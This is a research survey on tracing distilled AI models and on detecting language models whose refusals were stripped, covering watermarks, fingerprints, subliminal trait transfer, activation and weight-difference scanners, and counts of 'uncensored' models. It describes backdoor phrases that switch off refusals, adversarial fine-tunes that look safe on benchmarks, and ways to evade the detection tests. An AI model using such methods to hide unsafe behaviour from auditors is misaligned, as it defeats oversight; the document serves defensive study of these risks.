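Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude on 14 August 2026. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, adopted to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because the company doesn't yet have a reliable way to limit it to one region. The watermark contains no information about the user, their organisation or the conversation. Anthropic has since extended it to many older models and offers the detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers.

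Anthropic presents the watermark as a way to tell whether Claude helped write a text and does not mention distillation. The watermark might still leave a trace in models trained on Claude's output, as SynthID-Text did in both sets of experiments. Anthropic says the key works together with "a few words that come before", which suggests that the watermark is closer to the harder three-token setting than to the one-token setting.

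A rival may also be able to get unmarked text directly. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably carry the mark when a customer changes the temperature or two related settings. This exception doesn't apply to newer models, so it should matter less as Anthropic retires the older ones.

No provider appears to have publicly used a text watermark to prove distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in February 2026, six months before it announced Claude's watermark. TechInformed reported that Anthropic relied on matching internet addresses, data about the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic said it had traced accounts to particular researchers, which a watermark without user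 information could not have done.

ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises further accusations from September 2026, in which Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges targeting Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to Alibaba alone. Both models came out before the watermark, so much of the text in those exchanges was probably unmarked.

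The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the sources. If a company mixed answers from all four, each provider's watermark might cover only a small part of the training data.

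Even a clear match would not show how the student's developer got the text. Any Claude customer's answers can carry the mark, and people post many of them online, so a developer might collect marked text from the web without opening a Claude account. The experiments with mixed data suggest that the test would miss a small amount of marked text, but nobody has established how much marked web text a large model could train on before the test detected the mark. A provider alleging deliberate copying would still need other evidence, such as account records of who requested the answers.

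## What remains traceable when an open-weight model is distilled by its holder

Someone who has downloaded a model can distil it on their own computer. They choose the sampling program, so they can leave out any watermark applied during sampling. They can also see the full next-token probabilities of the downloaded model (the teacher) and train the student to match those, rather than only the text it generates. No provider has a record of the requests. Any evidence of the student's origin must therefore come from patterns in the teacher's outputs that the student has learned.

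### Why comparing weights no longer works

A student that starts from its own random weights inherits none of its teacher's, so the weight tests correctly classify the two models as independent. When Thakur and Khoury distilled small language models this way, the students' agreement with the teacher on the most likely next token rose by 1.4 percentage points, but their weights showed no sign of shared ancestry.

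Few people would start from random weights when good open models are available. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, by training a Qwen model on answers from its own model R1. A weight comparison should correctly link the result to Qwen, but it would reveal nothing about R1. Someone hiding a model's origin could likewise train any open model from another developer on the original model's answers. If they trained a second copy of the teacher instead, the student's weights would still match the teacher's.

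### Secret prompts and trained-in watermarks

A student model learns from the prompts its trainer uses, and the trainer doesn't know the developer's secret prompts. A mark that appears only in reply to a few exact prompts will therefore almost never transfer to the student.

Marks tied to a whole subject are more likely to survive distillation. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a fingerprint called PROSE and tests whether a student model learns it from 1,000 of the teacher's answers. The marked subject was school mathematics, and the other training questions were general instructions. When the training set contained no mathematics, none of 100 mathematics test questions revealed the mark. With 50 mathematics questions in the training set, 57 of the 100 test questions revealed it, well above the threshold of 22 for declaring a match, and with 800 such questions, 93 did. Test questions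 on other subjects never revealed the mark.

A watermark in all of a model's text is present whatever the text is about. Zhao and colleagues distilled a Llama-2-7B model carrying their MarkTune watermark into a student of the same size and design. At a 1% false-positive rate, they detected the watermark in 98.2% of the teacher's texts and 91.6% of the student's. Perplexity hardly changed, at 6.75 for the teacher and 6.81 for the student.

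This student, though, began as a copy of the unmarked Llama-2-7B from which Zhao and colleagues had made the teacher, rather than from random weights, and a shared starting point may make a mark easier to learn. They also trained it on the teacher's full probabilities, which contain more information than sampled text. They did not test smaller students or different designs, and they say no mark in a model's weights is known to survive when someone trains a new model from scratch on the marked outputs.

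### A mark designed for inheritance

*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, 2026) presents TwinMark, a watermark for image models that is meant to pass to students. A student can pick up a mark only through the output it imitates. In an image classifier, the outputs worth imitating are the features, which are the numbers it uses internally to represent an image, and the logits, which are the scores it gives to the possible labels. TwinMark puts the same secret message, 64 bits long in the main tests, into both.

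To mark the features, the owner picks L ordinary images and uses a secret key to generate a matrix Wₖ for each bit k. The score for that bit is

sₖ = (1/L) Σ u(x)ᵀ Wₖ u(x)

where u(x) is the list of features for image x, rescaled to length 1. The sign of the score gives the value of the bit, and the owner trains the teacher until the signs spell out the message. To mark the logits, the owner adds a small keyed pattern to the scores, with a different version for each label.

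Karim and colleagues set the threshold for detection at 46 matching bits out of 64. An unrelated model should get each bit right half the time, so it would reach that threshold about once in 3,200 tests.

They can also prove that specific bits survived in a particular student. Suppose the teacher's score for a bit is 0.30, and the measured difference between the two models' features could have shifted it by at most 0.20. The student's score is then at least 0.10, so the bit must be correct. This method guaranteed between 50 and 60 bits in each of ten students trained to match the teacher's features. It guaranteed none in the logits, although the ordinary test still detected the logit mark in all ten students trained to match the teacher's logits.

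The guarantee applies to a finished student model whose outputs the owner has measured, so it doesn't ensure in advance that a mark will survive. Someone can also defeat the feature test by rotating the features, which mixes their values without losing information.

Each mark passed only to students that imitated the output carrying it. In the other students, about half the bits were wrong, the rate expected by chance. Karim and colleagues also detected the relevant mark in 39 of 40 students of four other designs, none of which shared starting weights with its teacher. This is better evidence that a fresh student can inherit a mark than the MarkTune experiment provides. The marks lowered the teacher's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

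In its present form, TwinMark would probably do little for an open language model. Its logit pattern is added when the finished model runs, so someone with the weights could leave it out. Its feature mark is in the weights, but it passes only to students trained to match the teacher's features, so a student trained on the teacher's text would not pick it up. Karim and colleagues exclude services that return only a final label, and they did not test language models.

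### Hidden marks are hard to inherit

An experiment with robots shows why a mark that is well hidden may not reach a student. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, marked models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Before each short run of movements, such a model draws a list of random numbers, z. The owner replaces it with

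z′ = √(1 − β²) z + βr

where r is a list generated from a secret key and β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the mark. Because z and r both follow the standard normal distribution, z′ does too. Without the key, nobody can distinguish the marked numbers from ordinary ones. The owner can estimate z′ from the robot's movements and check whether it resembles r.

Liu and colleagues then trained students on the marked teachers' movements and ran the students with ordinary random numbers. Detection was no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.504 for one type of model and 0.508 for the other. The keyed numbers change every time, so their effects cancel out over many examples and leave no regular pattern for the student to copy.

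Another, more repetitive mark used a table of 20, 80 or 160 fixed adjustments to the random numbers, and the robot's current state determined which one applied. The teacher had the same slight bias whenever it returned to the same state, and students learned that bias. The AUC rose to between 0.74 and 0.87. But the random numbers no longer exactly followed the ordinary distribution, and the small table left far fewer possible keys for telling owners or customers apart.

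Someone who holds a robot model's weights could leave out both marks, because both work through the random numbers. The experiment is still relevant to marks in weights, because a student can learn only what recurs in its training data. The more often a mark repeats, the easier it is for a student to learn, and probably also for an adversary to notice.

### Recognising the teacher from the student's behaviour

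Even without a planted mark, a student model may pick up some of its teacher's writing patterns. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that grammatical patterns, such as frequent use of certain sequences of nouns, verbs and adjectives, were more useful for identifying the teacher than shared words and phrases, which were unreliable. The method chooses from a fixed list of possible teachers.

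Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. Each possible teacher answers the same questions, and the examiner computes

score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

Here ℓ_S is the student's average loss per token on the teacher's answers, which is low when the student assigns them high probability, and ℓ_R is the earlier version's loss on the same answers. Suppose the loss on teacher A's answers fell from 1.00 to 0.80, while the loss on B's fell from 0.72 to 0.70. The student still assigns higher probability to B's answers, perhaps because they are easy for any model to predict, but A has the higher score, 0.20 against 0.02.

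Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students and kept the 19 that had improved on their starting models. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Without the starting model for comparison, the same measure picked the wrong teacher for every student of two of the three teachers. The method also correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models. For one student design, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

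It is harder to tell whether the list includes the true teacher. Rawat and colleagues used students of two teachers to set a minimum lead for declaring a match, then tested students of the third. When they removed the true teacher from the list, the method wrongly matched the student to another model in 5 of 19 cases. Unusual instructions to the teacher also caused errors. When the examiner had only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method never identified R1. This should matter less for open teachers, since an examiner can run them and collect the reasoning.

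A student trained from random weights may have no earlier version to compare it with. An examiner could use a smaller model from the same developer instead, but distillation may have shaped that model too. The candidate lists also did not include a stripped model alongside its original. The two might write so similarly on harmless subjects that the method could identify the model family but not the version.

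Another method looks for unusual responses that a student shares with its teacher. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) adds short optimised strings to questions to steer the teacher's answers, without altering the teacher itself. A Llama-2 model scored 0.31 on this test before training and 0.88 after training on a Mistral model's ordinary answers. Scores on three rival fingerprints stayed the same or fell. This suggests that some traces that nobody planted can pass between model families, but the result comes from a single student.

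### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's preference from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides numbers, then train a student on the rest. After training, the student names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

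Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. Under certain conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights in roughly the same direction as the teacher's had moved, so the student also picks up traits that those outputs don't express. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights.

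A shared starting point for teacher and student now appears to help traits transfer a great deal, but not to be strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small Pythia models. They counted a trial as a clear transfer if the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison student did. With the same model as teacher and student, 97% of trials passed, and the median increase in preference among them was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% passed and the median increase was 0.8 points, though one student reached 61 points.

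*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer is weaker between different models because it relies on internal features specific to each model. Tang and colleagues also found a simpler channel in Pythia, where random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's were enough to produce 40–92% of the same-model transfer.

The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. In one setup, the trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set. Tang and colleagues did find it in Pythia after training all the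 weights, so the earlier paper's title seems too strong.

Subliminal learning is therefore a poor basis for tracing a fresh student. The signal is usually faint when the starting weights differ, and a preference for wolves wouldn't identify one teacher among many. All these students were also language models already, before training on the numbers.

### Whether missing refusals pass on

Safety behaviour can also pass to a student through harmless data. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) imitated a stripped teacher by suppressing the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. They trained a student, which began as a normal copy of the same model, on the teacher's answers to up to 1,000 harmless questions, and tested both teacher and student on 100 harmful requests.

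With the strongest suppression, the Llama-2 teacher complied with 97% of the requests and its student with 33%. The Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92% and its student with 60%. Students of the unaltered teachers complied with 2% and 6%, respectively. A partly suppressed Llama-2 teacher complied with 45% of requests, but its student complied with 5%. König and colleagues did not test teachers altered in a random direction, so it is unclear whether the loss of refusals came from suppressing that signal in particular.

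Studies of other student models and other harmful behaviour found similar effects. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that three student models became less inclined to avoid harm after learning ordinary tasks from a harm-accepting version of Qwen3-32B. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the teacher was a Mistral model. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe behaviour passed to AI agents, which take actions with software tools, even though the training data had been filtered. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose by 34 percentage points in one setting and 20 in another, but results varied widely between training runs.

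A holder who wants a student without refusals doesn't need to rely on such indirect effects, because the stripped teacher can answer harmful questions too. A student that starts from random weights would learn to refuse only if its training data contained refusals, and a thoroughly stripped teacher would write hardly any. Missing refusals in such a student wouldn't show that its teacher had been stripped, because any student that had never seen a refusal would behave the same way.

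No published experiment appears to have taken a marked open model, removed its refusals, distilled it into a fresh student and tested the student for both the mark and the missing refusals. The MarkTune result shows that a mark can pass to a closely related student, and König and colleagues show the same for missing refusals, but the two studies used different models and training methods.

### What distillation costs the holder

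Distilling into an existing model can take little training data. The MarkTune student trained on at most 164 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the roughly two trillion used to train Llama 2. But the student already had Llama 2's abilities, so this figure doesn't show how much data a new model would need to acquire them.

Distillation also does not always produce a better student. Five of the 24 student models in Rawat and colleagues' study did no better than the models they started from. In the TwinMark experiments, unmarked image teachers averaged 62.6% accuracy, while their students, trained with half as many passes through the data, averaged 58–60%. Liu and colleagues likewise list lost ability as a drawback of copying a robot model, along with the data and computing required.

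None of these experiments measured how much ability a current large language model loses when its holder distils it into a student with random starting weights. Transferring its abilities broadly would probably take far more than 164 million tokens of text, which the holder would have to pay to generate and train on. If this cost nearly as much as the original training, the holder could instead build a new model without safeguards, as Tamirisa and colleagues noted.

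## Telling whether a model's safety training has been removed

An examiner can reveal that a model is unsafe now by sending it harmful requests, but also needs the safer model it came from to show that someone changed it.

### What refusal tests can show

A refusal benchmark is a fixed list of harmful requests together with a judge, usually another language model, that decides whether each answer complies. Two such benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, can be run without access to the model's weights. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests in 44 categories, ranging from hate speech to unqualified medical advice. HarmBench takes more than 1,000 queries and 30 to 60 minutes per model, according to *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026).

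Safety benchmark scores can be unstable even when a benchmark contains many requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B five times on the same harmless instructions, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, the models' compliance rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 73% to 82%. Scores also differ between benchmarks. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical text, after which the model refused 79.5% of requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% in AdvBench.

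A model can look safer or less safe than its parent depending on the benchmark. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics became less harmful on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on part of BeaverTails. An examiner who chose the benchmark after seeing these scores could argue that fine-tuning had made the model safer or that it had made it less safe.

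Because the benchmark requests are public, someone can train a model to refuse them and still comply with other harmful ones. A model can also learn to comply only when a request takes a particular form. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) collected eight deliberately harmful fine-tunes of OpenAI models and five harmless ones. Some of the harmful models looked fairly safe on a standard benchmark of 330 requests. An AI agent that could run only this benchmark flagged the harmful models in 19.4% of audits, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

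The best version of the agent caught 56.2%, and it could read the training data, question the models before and after fine-tuning, and adapt the benchmark to what it had learned. An agent that could only question the two models caught 1.4%. A company that sells fine-tuning has the customer's training data, but an outsider examining an open model usually doesn't.

It is unclear how many public models hide unsafe behaviour in this way. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) describes specially built models that looked much safer in ordinary tests than in an audit of their internal signals. The same audit found only one modest sign of such a gap across five public models.

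### Looking for refusal inside the model

Messenger of Google Cloud built a scanner that examines a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model reads a prompt. Safety training tends to make the activations for harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters, and the scanner measures how far apart those clusters are.

1. Give the model 16 pairs of prompts that are alike except for the harm. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home.
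2. Record the activations at the last token of each prompt.
3. Average the activations for the harmful prompts, do the same for the harmless ones, and subtract. The result is the direction in which the two groups differ.
4. Measure how far along this direction each prompt lies, which gives one number per prompt.
5. Divide the distance between the two groups' averages by their typical spread.

In symbols,

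separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. The denominator is the pooled standard deviation.

Suppose three harmful prompts lie at 7, 8 and 9, and three harmless ones at 0, 2 and 4. The averages are 8 and 2, and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The pooled standard deviation is √((1 + 4)/2), or about 1.58, so the separation is 6/1.58, or about 3.8. If an edit moved the harmful prompts down to 4, 5 and 6, the separation would fall to about 1.9.

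The scanner tries the layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model and keeps the one with the largest separation. It repeats the process with two more sets of 16 pairs, one on attempts to override the model's instructions and one on requests it should refuse. The lowest of the three scores determines the result. A score above 3.5 is a pass, a score between 2.0 and 3.5 is a warning, and anything lower is critical. The edit in the example would therefore change the model's result from pass to critical.

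An examiner who has a trusted copy of the parent can also compare the two models' directions. Their cosine similarity is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The suspect fails this test if the similarity is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%.

A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, but it requires access to the weights. Quantization shouldn't cause many false alarms, since storing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 4 bits changed its scores by at most 4.4%.

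### How well the scanner works

Messenger scanned 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and gave each one 20 harmful requests. Models with a larger separation on the harmful-content prompts tended to comply less, with a correlation of −0.546 (p = 0.043). The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.423, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). To check the thresholds, Messenger set them using 13 of the models, classified the remaining one, and repeated this for every model. The scanner put 10 of the 14 models (71%) in the expected category.

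These measurements are rough. When Messenger resampled the 16 pairs, the typical 95% confidence interval for a score was 3.4 wide, nearly the whole distance from zero to the pass mark. The compliance rates are no more precise, because a rate near 50% on 20 requests has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

The more useful result is that the models without working refusals fall into four classes. The table gives the separation for harmful content and the similarity to the parent's direction or to the nearest official model's direction.

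| Class | Examples | Separation | Similarity | Compliance | Detected, according to Messenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training absent | Two base Llama models, two Dolphin models | 0.5–1.4 | 0.38 (one Dolphin model) | 75–95% | By both tests |
| Edit that shrinks the separation and rotates the direction | An abliterated Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 0.55 | 93% | By both tests |
| Edit that mainly rotates the direction | An abliterated Gemma-2-9B | 4.5 | 0.83 | 100% | Only by comparison with the parent |
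| Fine-tuning that leaves both intact | DarkIdol, made from Llama-3.1-8B | 5.5 | Preserved | 97% | By neither test |

The claim that the scanner detects the abliterated Gemma is doubtful. The model's average similarity of 0.83 is above the scanner's limit of 0.8, and its separation differed from the parent's by only about 15%, so it should pass under the stated rule. Messenger counts it as detected because its similarity drops as low as 0.70 in some layers. Whether the scanner catches such a model may therefore depend on which layer it uses.

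The scan fails more clearly on DarkIdol. The separation never fell below 4.0 in the layers Messenger measured, which run from 20% to 90% of the way through the model. The model apparently still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but answers both. Messenger therefore recommends sending harmful requests to any model that passes the scan.

### Unsafe models that nobody tampered with

The scanner also rated Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an unaltered official release from Mistral, as critical, with a separation of 1.39. Messenger counts the result as a success, since the model complied with 95% of the harmful requests despite its reputation as an ordinary chat model. That is fair if the purpose is to keep unsafe models out of a product, but the result would be a false positive if the scanner were used to detect tampering.

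Base models raise a similar problem. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.69 because it predates Meta's safety training. A lineage test would link it to the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but wouldn't show which came first. An examiner who relied only on shared ancestry and missing refusals could wrongly conclude that someone had made it by removing the safety training from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A developer can also train a chat model directly from a base model without ever teaching it to refuse, which is how Messenger says the Dolphin models were made. The result belongs to the Llama family and answers harmful requests, but it had no refusal training to remove. The examiner therefore has to identify both the suspect model's family and the version of the parent it came from.

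### Comparing the suspect with its parent

Once a lineage test and release dates have identified the parent, the examiner can give both models the same requests. Unless a file hash shows that the two are identical, the examiner then looks at what changed internally.

Comparing a model's answers with the original's can mislead if the two use different chat templates, because differences in the answers may come from the template instead of the edit. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) discarded its first results for an abliterated Gemma model for this reason and repeated the test with the original template.

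The most direct way to see what training changed is to subtract the parent's weights from the suspect's. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this for the matrices that write each layer's output, and split each difference into simple parts:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_parent = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part describes one change in the layer's behaviour. When the input resembles the pattern vᵢ, the suspect's layer adds more of the pattern uᵢ to its output than the parent's layer would, and σᵢ measures how strong this effect is. The parts with the largest σᵢ often correspond to what the model learned in fine-tuning.

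Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models with a backdoor, a secret phrase that switches off refusals. They monitored how strongly each conversation activated the main parts and flagged unusual values. In eight of nine setups this caught at least 93% of the answers that followed the secret phrase, with false positives below 1%. It caught 67% in the ninth, probably because the secret words also appeared in ordinary conversations.

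They then compared official chat models with their base versions, running a million conversations through each and having GPT-5.1 describe what activated each part most. Refusals appeared in 5.5% of the descriptions for Llama 3.1, 5.4% for Qwen 2.5 and 1.6% for OLMo. Training that adds refusals therefore leaves interpretable changes in the weights, and training that removes refusals may too. But the method can reveal only behaviour that occurs in the conversations.

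Differences in activations between a fine-tuned model and its parent can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through both models and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They translated this average into the words it most resembled. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, which exaggerated what the model had learned. For instance, a model trained on false facts about baking brought recipes into unrelated answers.

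An AI agent that had these results and could ask each model five questions identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions. But each of these models had learned one narrow thing, and none was an abliterated or "uncensored" release. Broad chat training left little or no trace. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents mostly failed.

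### A test designed for missing refusals

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combines the two kinds of comparison. The activation part resembles Messenger's scanner, but it measures the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the parent's refusal direction and divides it by the parent's own gap:

ρ = gap(suspect) / gap(parent)

A value near 1 means that the refusal signal is intact, and a value near 0 means that it has gone. The weight part measures how far the change is concentrated in a single pattern:

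E = σ₁² / Σ σᵢ²

If the strengths are 3, 1 and 1, E is 9/11, or about 0.82. If all three are equal, E is about 0.33. Removing refusals often takes a concentrated edit, which gives a high E. Hurtado puts the two measures on a common scale and adds them, so that a low ρ and a high E both raise the suspicion score.

Hurtado tested this on 57 public models without refusals and 37 harmless derivatives from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including DeepSeek's versions of Qwen. The combined score had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the activations alone and 0.90 for the weights alone. With a threshold set on other model families, the test detected 90% of the models without refusals and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. On the same models, Messenger's two tests detected 35% and 42%.

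The sample is small, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. The weight measure also can't distinguish removing refusals from strengthening them. When Hurtado trained an abliterated model to refuse again, E was still 1.0. The activation measure should separate the two cases, but none of the 37 harmless models had strengthened refusals.

The result also depends on having the right parent. If the examiner takes the uploader's word for which model is the parent, and that model has itself been stripped, there may be little difference to find. Hurtado therefore recommends getting the parent from a source that the parent's publisher has vouched for. Someone who knows the test and controls the weights can also train a model to pass it.

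Still, a lineage test followed by this kind of comparison is the closest thing to tamper evidence now available for open models. The public original shows how the model used to behave, so the method doesn't need a planted mark that breaks when someone tampers with the model. If the suspect derives from a model that refused harmful requests, and the refusal signal has disappeared, the loss happened somewhere between the two, which is much stronger evidence than a low benchmark score.

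### Refusals lost by accident

The comparison can't easily show that anyone meant to remove the refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that training on ordinary, harmless instructions could weaken a model's safeguards, and later studies have repeatedly confirmed this. Fraser and colleagues saw compliance with harmful requests rise in every combination of model and harmless data they tried. Compliance rose much less when they trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, so the unfamiliar content seems to matter more than fine-tuning itself.

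Harmless fine-tuning can reduce a model's refusals as much as deliberate removal of its safety training. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmless data, producing 16 variants, and averaged each variant's refusal rate over seven benchmarks. Fifteen had lower refusal rates than the original models. Training on mathematics lowered the rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. Training on computer code barely affected Qwen3-4B but cut the rate for Llama-3.2-3B from 78.1% to 13.6%. In a separate example, training on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors lowered a model's refusal rate on HarmBench by 29.5 points.

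A deliberate edit may change a model's behaviour only slightly. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B with the official chat version. An abliterated copy lost 1.9 points on the paper's 100-point safety scale, while a model fine-tuned to write code lost 3.1 and one fine-tuned to operate software tools lost 5.7. An examiner who ranked the three by lost safety would suspect the abliterated model least. Its loss may have been small because the official model already complied with 57% of Messenger's harmful requests.

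Differences in weights and activations give some evidence of whether the safety training was removed by accident. An accident is plausible if the model also learned a great deal about contract law, but much harder to believe if the refusal signal disappeared and almost nothing else changed. Many cases will fall in between. For example, an "uncensored" model may have learned to write better stories in the same training run.

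Accidental loss of safety training may also escape the activation tests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning causes this loss by disrupting a mechanism near the model's output that produces refusals. If the model still represents harmful requests as before, its separation could stay high, as DarkIdol's did. The scan could then give the same result for an intact model, one that lost its safety training by accident and one that was deliberately changed.

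Hurtado's false-positive rate does not show how often accidental loss of refusals would be mistaken for deliberate removal. The 37 models in the harmless group were labeled by how people had made them, regardless of whether they still refused harmful requests. A harder test would use only harmless fine-tunes that had lost most of their refusals. Egler and colleagues ran into this problem with their AI agent, which often gave harmless fine-tunes high risk scores, sometimes because the training had weakened their safeguards.

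Hurtado suggests that a flag should lead to manual review rather than automatic rejection. The reviewer can then consider evidence that scans don't provide, such as the training data or the publisher's description. For example, DarkIdol passed both of Messenger's tests, but its publisher had put "Uncensored" in the model's name.

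## Finding safety-stripped models on public hosting sites

Most stripped models known to researchers are labeled as such in their name, tags or description, as DarkIdol is, presumably because people who want a model without refusals search for words like "uncensored". Three large studies have counted stripped models on Hugging Face mainly by searching for such words.

### Counting models by their labels

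The most recent count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs, an AI security company, searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and checked everything published by 15 accounts known for producing many such models. It found 17,727 repositories, the pages where people publish a model's files. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them into categories, and GPT-5 rejected 30% as irrelevant.

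The rest included 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies. A compressed copy is usually a quantized version of an original, and making one doesn't require removing any safeguards. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's decisions against human judgement, so all these figures are approximate.

Publishers added about 89 original stripped models a month until late 2025, when a new tool reduced stripping a model to a single command. Over the next four and a half months, they averaged about 338 a month.

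*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. To test whether the labels were accurate, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and five originals. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the originals with 19.2%. An earlier preprint of the paper (2025) reported 74.1% and 18.8%.

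The labels therefore seem mostly accurate, though 20 models is a small sample and the selection favoured large, recent ones. Some of the requests tested compliance with Chinese rules on matters such as social stability, and many people outside China would not consider all of those requests unsafe to answer.

A keyword search misses models whose descriptions don't contain the expected words. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to find these models through their links to other models and datasets. One model's description, for example, didn't mention safeguards but listed a training dataset known to contain harmful material. They built a graph of 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets, linking two items whenever published information showed that one was made from the other. A classifier then labelled each model as censored or uncensored, and each dataset as censored,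 de-aligned (with refusals and ethical content removed) or toxic (containing harmful content).

The classifier turns the published information about each model or dataset u into a list of numbers, hᵤ. For each item v, it then combines the lists of the items linked to it:

h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

Here W is a matrix learned in training, and αᵥᵤ is the weight the classifier gives to the link between v and u. If a model has an uninformative description but an uncensored parent and a toxic training dataset, both links make the classifier more likely to label it "uncensored".

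This method correctly classified 98.85% of models with known labels, compared with 85% for a Llama model that read the descriptions and 74% for a keyword search. Lin and colleagues took these labels from the models' own descriptions and tags and from a directory of uncensored models. The 98.85% therefore measures how well the classifier reproduces what people say about a model, which may differ from how the model behaves.

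In a smaller test of behaviour, Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 models that the classifier had labelled uncensored and 22 that it had labelled censored. The models labelled uncensored answered 69% of the prompts without refusing, compared with 23% for those labelled censored.

### Why the totals differ

| Study | Data collected up to | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
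| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 | Original stripped models only |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 11,635 | Originals and compressed copies |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Originals and copies found by keywords, including "roleplay" and "unlock" |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Originals, copies and models that never had safety training |

The totals differ mainly in whether they include copies. Without compressed copies, Lin and colleagues' total drops to 2,951, close to the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found.

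The two figures are close partly by luck. Lin and colleagues count any model without working safeguards, even if nobody removed them. Their most downloaded example, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an official base model. Their data also start in 2022, two years earlier than 10a Labs' data. But they stopped collecting before the new tool appeared, and more than 40% of 10a Labs' originals date from after that.

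### Why removing one repository achieves little

10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, but one publisher's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Other people had made these copies and published them from their own accounts, in several file formats. Many stripped models are also available from Ollama, a separate registry where users can install a model with one command. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other hosting sites.

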